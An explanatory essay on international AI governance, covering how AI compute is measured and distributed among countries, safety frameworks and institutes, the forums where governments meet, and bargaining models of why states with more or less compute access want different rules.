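# Compute access, safety frameworks and the divergence between countries' AI policies

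## Compute, safety frameworks and the forums where governments meet

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A few countries control most of the compute behind frontier models, which are the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Other countries depend on those few for compute. Governments also disagree about which dangers of AI need rules. Both differences were apparent in Geneva in July 2026, when the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics and civil society in the preceding months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive* (2026), a press release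 from the UN agency for digital technologies.

Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site lists high-performance computing for developing countries under this heading. A government that puts capacity-building first is therefore asking for compute, among other things, and may still care about safety. The ranking that ITU reported groups respondents by type, not by country, so it cannot show whether the governments with the fewest chips produced the result. After the meeting, its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, observed that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, according to the condensed version of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue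 on AI Governance*. These gaps affect governing because a ministry with no engineers and no hardware can hardly check a model that it imports.

Governments need common terms and definitions before they can manage AI together, as the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, argued in its submission to the Dialogue. Governments use "access" and "safety", for example, loosely.

### What compute is and how to count it

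An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. Developers link thousands of these chips together because a single chip cannot hold the largest models or finish training them in a useful amount of time.

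Training sets a model's weights. The developer's software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually train a large model in one big data centre or a few closely connected ones. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. Requests do not depend on one another, so an operator can spread them over many smaller sites.

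A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the training compute of a typical language model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a thousand-token answer with it takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so some 45 billion answers use as much compute as the training run. A service that gives 500 million such answers a day reaches that total in three months. A country can therefore run a model that it could never have trained, but it still needs a great deal of hardware, or access to someone else's, if its whole population is to use the model every day.

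FLOP measure the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measure speed. Press reports often confuse the two. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s would finish the training run above in about 18 days. Laws with a training-compute threshold presume that a model needs extra scrutiny if its training used more than a set number of operations, regardless of how fast the chips performed them.

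Megawatts measure the electricity that a data centre can draw. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so 10,000 chips need around 14 megawatts. Analysts like the unit because they can often learn a site's power supply from permits and utility filings, whereas companies keep their chip counts secret. Megawatts are only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt and two data centres of equal power can differ severalfold in what they compute.

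### Owning chips, renting them, or using a model hosted abroad

A country's compute access is its ability to obtain chips, rent them through the cloud, or use models that run on them elsewhere. A different party can end each arrangement. A supplier state is one whose laws reach the firms that make leading chips or frontier models. In practice, the supplier states are the United States and, increasingly, China. A dependent state relies on chips, cloud services or models under another state's legal control.

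Owning chips gives a country the most secure access to compute. The main way to stop a country from acquiring them is an export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a good, software or technology to a foreign country or person. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a preprint by two Accenture staff, points out that American firms design most of the advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. In its submission to the UN Dialogue, the think tank CFG identified three companies as bottlenecks in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors that AI runs on, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and Nvidia has most of the market for AI chips. Nvidia is subject to the export law of the United States, where developers train many of the leading models,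 and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments can require licences too. CFG therefore goes too far when it says that these firms answer neither to the state that uses a model nor to the state that trains it.

Refusing an export licence stops the next shipment, but chips that have already arrived keep working. Their owner may lose access to repairs, software updates and replacements, and the chips fall further behind with each new generation. Owning them therefore gives a country some years of independence before it needs the supplier again.

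A country's firms and ministries can also rent computing power from a cloud company, which lets them use its chips remotely and bills them by time. The company can end the service under its contract, its home government can forbid it to serve certain customers, and the government of the place where the data centre stands can close the site. If a foreign company runs a data centre on home soil, that company and its government can still cut off the service. Singh and Sengupta make the same distinction for data. They say that a law requiring firms to store data inside the country does not stop foreign entities from managing it, and that what they call data sovereignty would also require control of the equipment and software. They note that the European Union relies on American cloud providers. Customers who lose a cloud service can move to another if they kept copies of their data and models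 and another provider has chips free.

The cheapest arrangement is to use a model that its developer hosts abroad. The user's software sends requests to the developer's servers through an interface called an API and receives answers, while the model's weights stay on those servers. The developer can close an account, block a country, alter the model or retire it, and its government can order it to do so. Singh and Sengupta suggest that a state may come to rely on foreign APIs for services such as speech recognition and translation without having decided to. Users who lose access have no copy of the model to run, as happened to foreign users of two American models in June 2026.

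An open-weight model makes its users less dependent on the developer, who has published the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Once a hospital has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot practically take them back. The hospital still needs its own or rented chips, and it depends on the developer for the next version. Singh and Sengupta warn that dependence can also return gradually as operators update a model, retrain it on users' feedback and connect it to outside services.

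The same paper sets out in an equation why chips alone do not give a country control of its models:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

M is the country's control over its models on a scale from 0 to 1, x is its spending on models, and a is the capacity that each unit of spending yields. D and C are its capacities in data and compute, also from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly they reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5 and D is 0.8, raising C from 0.1 to 0.8 lifts the last term from 0.04 to 0.32. With no usable data, more chips add nothing to that term. Singh and Sengupta conclude that control is hard to achieve if either data or compute lags. Their equation supports this only for a country short of money, because the spending term approaches 1 as spending rises, even if C is zero. They also chose the form of the equation and did not estimate it from data. The practical case for their conclusion is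 stronger than the algebra, because models need hardware to run.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is the set of rules, tests and institutions by which a government decides which AI risks count and what developers must do about them. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Amrita Sengupta, 2026) describes AI safety as the technical, institutional and regulatory work of making systems reliable and secure and of preventing harm to individuals, communities, democratic institutions and societies. This description covers both a forged video of a candidate and a model that helps somebody build a weapon. One government may therefore concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons and another on discrimination or child safety, and both can accurately call their policies AI safety.

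Once a government has chosen which risks to test for, it has to decide whether developers, outside auditors or the state will do the testing. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. Britain set up the first publicly funded one in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that Sengupta reads as a turn towards narrower security work. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singapore's institute works on testing in several languages, and India designed its institute around research with Indian datasets. An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give it access or the law requires the developer to do so. CAISI relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google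 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A framework also has to settle which steps are compulsory and what happens when a model fails. The authorities might fine the developer, order a repair or keep the product off the market, or they might have no power to act. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 leaves much of this open. Developers may volunteer up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but there is no test for the model to fail. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licence or clearance and does not directly mention testing.

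Developers publish their own safety policies, which they often call frameworks too. A company typically commits to measuring certain dangerous abilities in its models and adding safeguards when a model reaches a set level. The company judges its own compliance and can change the policy when it likes. The policy covers the company's models wherever it sells them but does not bind competitors. A company that breaks its policy mainly risks its reputation, unless a law or contract makes the commitment enforceable. A government's rules can bind every developer in its market and carry penalties, but they apply only within its jurisdiction.

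Some arrangements fall between the two, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of advanced economies began in 2023. Governments wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies choose whether to publish reports answering the governments' questions about how they manage risk in line with the code.

### Where governments take these disagreements

Governments discuss AI in overlapping groups, and the table lists the most relevant ones. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The World AI Cooperation Organization is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Most of the details come from Sengupta and from Tanner and colleagues.

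| Forum | Date | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026; Geneva planned for 2027 | Varies with the host's invitations and who signs | None; political declarations |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Since May 2023 | G7, with support from partner governments | None; voluntary code and company reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Since May 2024; new name since December 2025 | Nine countries and the European Commission | None; technical cooperation |
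| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | European and other states that join | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Resolution in 2025, first report in 2026 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None; scientific reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Resolution in 2025, first session in July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN member states | None; discussion and a co-chairs' summary |
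| Pax Silica | Since December 2025 | 24 signatories in June 2026 | None; non-binding declaration |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed on 16 July 2026 | 29 founding signatories, 38 by November 2026 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |

The Council of Europe convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, while the Shanghai agreement sets up an organisation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists broad aims for the organisation, such as promoting international cooperation and global governance. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters in November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. He also put the number of founding members at 38, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian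 newspaper La Verità.

Membership figures also need care. All 193 UN member states had the right to attend the Geneva meeting, and delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 as sitting at one table. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, but neither China nor India is on its founding list. Countries can join both the American-led and Chinese-led groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later sent a deputy prime minister to Shanghai to sign China's agreement.

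The UN's scientific panel has a more secure future than its Dialogue. The General Assembly gave the panel a three-year remit, while the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

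## Which countries have AI compute

The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which calls for middle-sized countries to build frontier models together, gives the same two shares and puts the European Union's at 5%. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the combined share of the United States and China at 90%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes the 90% from CNAS.

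These figures seem to rest on a single count, so they do not confirm one another. Abecassis and colleagues and CNAS both cite a web page by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, and the UN panel's shares match that page. The underlying dataset comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

### How the researchers counted the machines

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for large AI systems that had started running by early 2025. A system qualified if it used AI chips, was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it started running. They estimated each system's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the chips' advertised peak speed. They then removed duplicates, doubtful cases and planned systems, and added up the performance of the remaining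 470 by country.

The panel's phrase "top 500" is misleading because these were only the machines that the researchers could find, which they estimate make up 10–20% of the world's capacity. Their coverage was about 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon and zero for Apple. They found less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself, which probably makes the American share too low. They found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, which makes the Chinese share too low.

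Pilz and colleagues still consider the national shares reliable, partly because a market estimate of China's total capacity implied that they had found 10–20% of it, a similar share to that in the United States. That range leaves a lot of room for error. If they found 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be twice the published one, and if the percentages were reversed, it would be half.

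The 1% rule also misses small countries. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips to qualify. A university that switched on 500 chips that spring would not be counted. India's public programme had 34,381 AI chips spread over 14 cloud companies, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). The average was under 2,500 per company, so some of these sites could fall below such a threshold.

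China's position also depends on the unit. The published shares are based on performance in a 16-bit number format, in which the American machines reach 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second, the Chinese 1.9 × 10²⁰ and those in the European Union 5.6 × 10¹⁹. Pilz and colleagues also convert the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The United States has 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. China's total is about a fifth of the American total in 16-bit operations but about an eighth in H100-equivalents, which give extra credit to chips that can use a faster 8-bit format. Neither measure is a good guide to inference performance. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but can match it on some inference work because its memory is fast.

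Epoch AI's page still gives its shares as of May 2025. Abecassis and colleagues give totals for October 2025, probably from the same dataset: 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. China's total had doubled since March, while the American total had grown by about a quarter. Some of that growth may come from machines researchers had previously missed, since Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system can change the distribution significantly. Epoch AI expected xAI's second Memphis site alone to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents when complete, more than the October total for the United States.

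By rough estimate, the United States hosts several times as much AI compute as China, which hosts perhaps two or three times as much as the European Union. Estimates of each country's share are too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell by a few percentage points in a year.

Other common statistics measure something other than compute. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, as MeriTalk reported from Stanford's annual AI Index. This figure includes buildings that hold ordinary web servers as well as those that hold AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also counts notable AI models, of which American developers released 50 in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5. China looks much closer to the United States by this count because a small model counts as much as a huge one. The writer Dror Poleg added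 up the compute used to train such models and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

### Location, ownership and the law over the chips

Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" about 75% of AI compute, but Epoch AI measured where the machines are located. Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not show who owns or uses it, since owners are sometimes based abroad and many systems are available remotely through the cloud.

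A data centre can be in one country while its owner, operator or chip supplier is from another. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors the emirate's government cloud, which runs in the United Arab Emirates, but the American company Oracle operates it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to the CNAS index. In Epoch AI's data, the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans a one-gigawatt site in Gujarat with an Indian owner and Nvidia chips. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, plans a site in New Jersey that would count towards the American total once it is running, despite its European owner.

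Ranking countries by ownership would probably raise the American share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, and they run data centres on several continents. Pilz and colleagues published only a split between private and public owners, so there is no comparable percentage for each country. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in their dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The largest known publicly owned machine, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. The US government owns few of the machines, so its power over compute comes mostly from its authority over companies.

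The American lead is even larger when measured by whose law governs the chips. Export licensing gives the US government some control over most advanced AI chips outside China and many inside it, because Chinese companies also bought Nvidia hardware. Europe drops from third place to almost nothing on this measure, apart from the Dutch government's control over chipmaking machines. China is the only other country with a substantial supply of AI chips designed at home.

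The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects shows how common this dependence is. Sovereign AI is a government's aim to control some or all of what its country's AI depends on, and the index lists projects for domestic compute, models or data that have government backing and substantial public money. It excludes the United States and China, according to its methodology memo, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by August, though 40% of those countries had only one project.

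About 63% of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and roughly half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. These figures understate the dependence. For example, the entry for A.X K1, a large South Korean model, names only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly shifts a country's exposure from one American supplier to another.

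The index is less useful for ranking countries by compute, because it counts projects of any size. A French project with 112 AMD chips and the Abu Dhabi cloud, with its $3.54 billion budget, each count as one entry. The investment figures also mix money already spent with plans governments have only announced. By these figures, the top ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

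### What training and serving a model would cost a mid-sized country

A mid-sized country might realistically have $300 million of public money for AI. Disclosed totals outside the ten biggest spenders rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, and they can cover several years.

The country could not afford to train a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the normal unit for frontier work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion. They rely partly on consultancies' web pages, but their price per chip is consistent with Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus of $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. At that price, the country's entire budget would buy about 8,600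 chips and leave nothing for the building, electricity or engineers. A frontier cluster would cost 10 to 19 times the budget, and renting one for a single training run would cost nearly four times the budget.

Serving an existing model to the public sector is much cheaper. Suppose that 500,000 public employees each send 20 requests a day to an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and that each request uses 2,500 tokens for the question, any attached documents and the answer:

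500,000 × 20 × 2,500 = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day

2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a day

If all the requests arrive within eight working hours, the chips must perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵, but chips that answer requests often run well below their peak. At 10% of peak, the service needs about 1,200 chips. Doubling that to allow for busy periods and breakdowns gives 2,400 chips, which cost about $85 million, or 28% of the budget. These chips would need 4 to 6 megawatts, based on the power figures in Syed and colleagues. Woodward and Rogoyski give 130 to 180 megawatts for the 100,000-chip cluster. Their rough estimate for a domestic service of this kind is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

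The cost of inference depends on the number of users, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, so a government can begin with one ministry and add chips later. Frontier training costs the same for a country of five million people as for one of 300 million, and the richest developers keep raising that cost. Hardware for the leading machines became 1.9 times as expensive each year from 2019 to 2025. But better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so matching last year's performance keeps getting cheaper.

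Errors in the prices would not change the conclusion. Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but a cluster at a third of the price would still cost three to six times the country's budget. The cost of serving the model is more sensitive to the choice of model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a single copy would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and a public service would need many copies. Opening the service to the whole population would raise the cost further.

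### Four positions

Countries fall into four rough groups based on money and legal control. The Emirates can pay for data centres on a scale few governments can match, but they accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get the chips. India has enough hardware to serve many public bodies and train smaller models, but its public pool has about a sixth as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. Bangladesh's national AI policy calls for the government to buy chips centrally, but Syed and colleagues found nothing in it on where to put them or how to power them from an unreliable grid. China still uses American chips, but it belongs with the suppliers because it can equip other countries with its own.

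The table takes its hardware figures from Pilz and colleagues, CNAS, and Syed and colleagues.

| Position | Example | Hardware | Whose law can restrict supply | What is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | United States, China | 850,000 and 110,000 H100-equivalents found in March 2025 | Mainly their own; American law also restricts China's imports | Training frontier models |
| Well-funded buyer | United Arab Emirates | More than 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud; a campus of up to 5 gigawatts planned | American law, through the chips and the cloud operators | Very large data centres, on American conditions |
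| Regional power with some capacity | India | 34,381 chips at 14 cloud companies | Mostly American law, through the chips | Serving the public sector and training smaller models |
| Country with almost none | Bangladesh | A policy of buying chips centrally, without a plan for sites or power | The law of whichever country hosts its cloud services and models | Using models hosted abroad and small open-weight models |

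## Why governments with different access want different rules

A rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release would burden the United States and China far more than Bangladesh, because most of the developers are American or Chinese. Bangladesh's government might support the rule if it thought the tests would prevent enough harm at home. Political scientists have used this kind of reasoning since the 1990s to explain support for environmental treaties. It is also a simple way to explain how a country's access to compute could shape the AI rules its government wants.

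### Comparing the harm avoided with the cost

Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta developed the argument in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). They asked why some governments press for strict pollution treaties while others resist them, and they looked at two quantities. A country's ecological vulnerability is the damage that it suffers from the pollution. Its abatement costs are what it would have to spend to cut the pollution, as a share of national income. Put as simply as possible, a government backs a rule when:

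expected harm avoided > cost of the rule

*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), a later restatement, rates each country as high or low on vulnerability to pollution and on the cost of the rule, without calculating the difference between the two. This produces four types. "Pushers" are vulnerable and face low costs, so they demand strict rules. "Draggers" are less vulnerable and face high costs, so they resist. "Intermediates" are vulnerable but face high costs, while "bystanders" have low vulnerability and low costs. Both favour rules somewhere between those that pushers and draggers want.

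A country can change type. West Germany announced an end to ozone-depleting chemicals after concluding that substitutes were nearly ready for the market. It had already changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned the extent of the damage to their own forests. The forests had been deteriorating before that, so the government's perception of harm mattered as well as the harm itself.

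The model has a mixed record. It largely fitted the negotiations over the ozone layer. On acid rain it explained only what the pushers did, and governments of the other three types mostly did little. A researcher named Rowlands applied it to the climate policies of 24 countries and predicted 11 correctly. With three possible responses to choose from, random guessing would get about eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta claim only that the model gives a first estimate of where countries will stand.

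### What the model predicts for the four positions

For AI, the harm might be cyberattacks, fraud or an accident involving a powerful model. The cost includes testing, delayed products and lost sales. Under a rule on frontier developers, the two suppliers pay most. Their governments should be draggers if they expect little harm and intermediates if they expect a lot. Their position therefore depends on how they judge the danger and can't be determined by counting their chips.

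The Emirates have less frontier development to restrain, but their data centres would lose value if the rule reduced demand for training. They also depend on American export licences, and supporting a rule that Washington opposed might put the next shipment of chips at risk. India's developers train smaller models, so India would probably accept a rule with a high training-compute threshold and resist one with a low threshold. Bangladesh would lose almost nothing under either version, so it would be a pusher if its government fears the harm and a bystander otherwise.

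These predictions change when the duty falls on the organisations that use AI. Auditing every public-sector AI system is expensive for a government with few engineers, though manageable for one with many. Bangladesh could therefore support strict duties for foreign developers and oppose them for its own ministries without contradicting itself.

The model may also help explain why governments at the Geneva dialogue put capacity-building first. A dependent state may expect to gain more from hardware and training than from any safety rule, even one that places no burden on it.

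With AI, unlike in the pollution cases, a supplier state can limit some dangers by refusing to sell, and foreign buyers then bear much of the cost. An export control may look like a cheap safety measure to the government that imposes it, even though its own chip companies lose sales.

### States that control a hub

Refusing to sell works best when buyers cannot buy elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain this power without planning to. Companies build international networks for efficiency, and new users tend to join the hubs that already have the most users, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. The government with legal authority over a hub can then collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

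Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to find organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, according to a book review in Lawfare.

To exploit a hub, a government needs both legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders. The United States could require internet companies to hand over information (the panopticon effect), but it had no institutions for making them shut other states out (the chokepoint effect).

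American authority over AI chips, cloud companies and model developers meets both conditions for a chokepoint. Requiring cloud companies to report their large foreign customers would add something like the panopticon effect. As with SWIFT, the United States needs partners for some of this, because ASML's machines come under Dutch law. Its power is also weaker over models than over chips, because open-weight models are closer to the goods Farrell and Newman exclude, which many suppliers sell and which need no shared network.

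A supplier that controls a hub in the network has another reason to resist international rules. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A treaty that guaranteed access to chips would remove that advantage, even if the supplier lost nothing else by complying. Dependent states want limits on the supplier's ability to cut off access, or a second supplier.

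Dependence also varies across the AI supply chain. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites work showing that a country can be strong in regulation and weak in chips or cloud services. The European Union, for example, has little compute, but foreign developers who want European customers must follow European law. Farrell and Newman treat this power, which comes from market size, as separate from control of a hub.

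### Leaders with two audiences

Governments contain and answer to groups with different interests. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other they need the support of legislators, ministries, companies and voters. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

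A leader with a small win-set risks getting no deal, but can also get more from the other side by pointing out that anything less would fail at home. During the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. A powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The summit helped these groups overcome their opponents, which they probably could not have done without foreign pressure. That pressure would have failed without their support.

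An AI agreement would face similar politics. A science ministry might want safety rules that a finance ministry thinks too expensive, and a foreign offer of chips could change the outcome. An American president who promised chips would need the support of officials, companies and perhaps Congress, and would have to worry about what a successor might do. Putnam distinguishes a government that breaks its word because it benefits from cheating from one that cannot win domestic approval for its promise. Foreign partners may find it hard to tell the two apart, and inspections help only against deliberate cheating.

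### Three bargaining situations

Even when governments know what they want, their chances of agreeing depend on how their interests fit together. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, and the first number in each cell belongs to the state named on the left. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle such games, links standard-setting to the first table's structure and capability races to the second's.

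Suppose that two states want a common format for reporting safety tests, but each prefers its own.

| | State B uses A's format | State B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **State A uses A's format** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two governments can argue for years about which format to use, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by leaving it, so the agreement needs little enforcement. A state that controls a hub has an advantage in that argument, because others need to be compatible with its companies.

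A race between two states to build more capable models is harder to stop because each does best by racing while the other holds back, even though both would rather hold back together than race together.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, two governments each choose whether to race to develop AI or hold back. Each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 points. They would have scored 3 each if both had held back. An agreement to hold back needs inspections, and penalties large enough to cancel the one-point gain from racing.

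Fear of a shared disaster can change these incentives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a race between two blocs that carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both. Suppose that racing by either state creates a 10% chance that each loses 20 points, an expected loss of 2. Racing alone now brings 2 points and joint restraint still brings 3, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. If the rival races, racing brings 0 and restraint brings −1. The two states can now keep an agreement without penalties as long as they trust each other and agree that the danger is large. Two governments with equal compute may still disagree about the size of the danger.

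In other cases, one side has nothing to gain. Suppose a supplier wants a dependent state to monitor who uses its data centres and report suspicious customers. The supplier gains 3 from these duties, and the dependent state loses 2.

| | Dependent state accepts duties | Dependent state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier signs** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Supplier does not sign** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The dependent state refuses, and better inspections would not change that. The supplier could instead use its control of a hub and threaten to end access worth 3 that the dependent state already has. The dependent state would then lose 3 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so it would accept. It would be worse off than before the threat and have a strong reason to look for another supplier.

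### Exchanging access for safety duties

The supplier could also pay reluctant governments to win them over. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recommend payments that are small for the donor and large for the recipient. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers have also suggested extra incentives for joining an AI treaty, such as a shared research programme.

Suppose new access to compute is worth 3 to the dependent state and leaves the supplier worse off by 2, perhaps because some chips might reach a rival. The safety duties have the same values as before. These numbers are illustrative.

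| | Dependent state accepts duties | Dependent state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier grants access** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **Supplier withholds access** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Neither government benefits from its own concession, but if they exchange concessions, each receives 3 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 1. The incentives are now the same as in the race, since each government would do best by taking the other's concession and withholding its own. Linking the two issues therefore makes a deal possible but also gives both sides a reason to cheat.

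The dependent state has to judge how likely the supplier is to keep its word. Suppose that it takes on the duties immediately and expects the supplier to withdraw access, before it has been of any use, with probability p. Its expected gain is:

3(1 − p) − 2

The state's expected gain is positive only if p, the risk of withdrawal, is below one third. At a 20% risk the state expects to gain 0.4, and at 40% it expects to lose 0.2. More generally, if the state values access at B and the burden of the duties at C, it expects to gain when p is below 1 − C/B. The supplier can make the same calculation about the risk that the dependent state will neglect its duties, and with these numbers the limit is again one third.

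The limit assumes that the dependent state cannot recover the cost of its duties and that withdrawal destroys the whole value of access. If the state could drop its duties at no loss as soon as access ended, its expected gain would be (1 − p)(3 − 2), which is positive unless withdrawal is certain. The second assumption holds for a hosted model but not for chips already delivered. If half the value survived withdrawal, the limit would rise from one third to two thirds. A government that distrusts its supplier should therefore ask for chips and offer duties it can reverse. A supplier that distrusts its customer would rather offer a hosted model in return for duties that are hard to undo.

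Governments sometimes keep such bargains without much protection. The Bonn agreement did not stage the concessions, and West Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. Carter still kept his promise because breaking it would have damaged him politically. Putnam notes that cheating is less tempting when governments expect to keep dealing with one another, as these did. The withdrawal of two American models from foreign users in June 2026 gave dependent states a reason to raise their estimates of p.

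More elaborate models still depend on invented values. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses how governments might propose, join and restart AI agreements, uses assumed values for national benefits and costs. Such models can show which conditions matter, but not whether the real risk of withdrawal is above or below the limit for any particular country.

### Other explanations for the same policies

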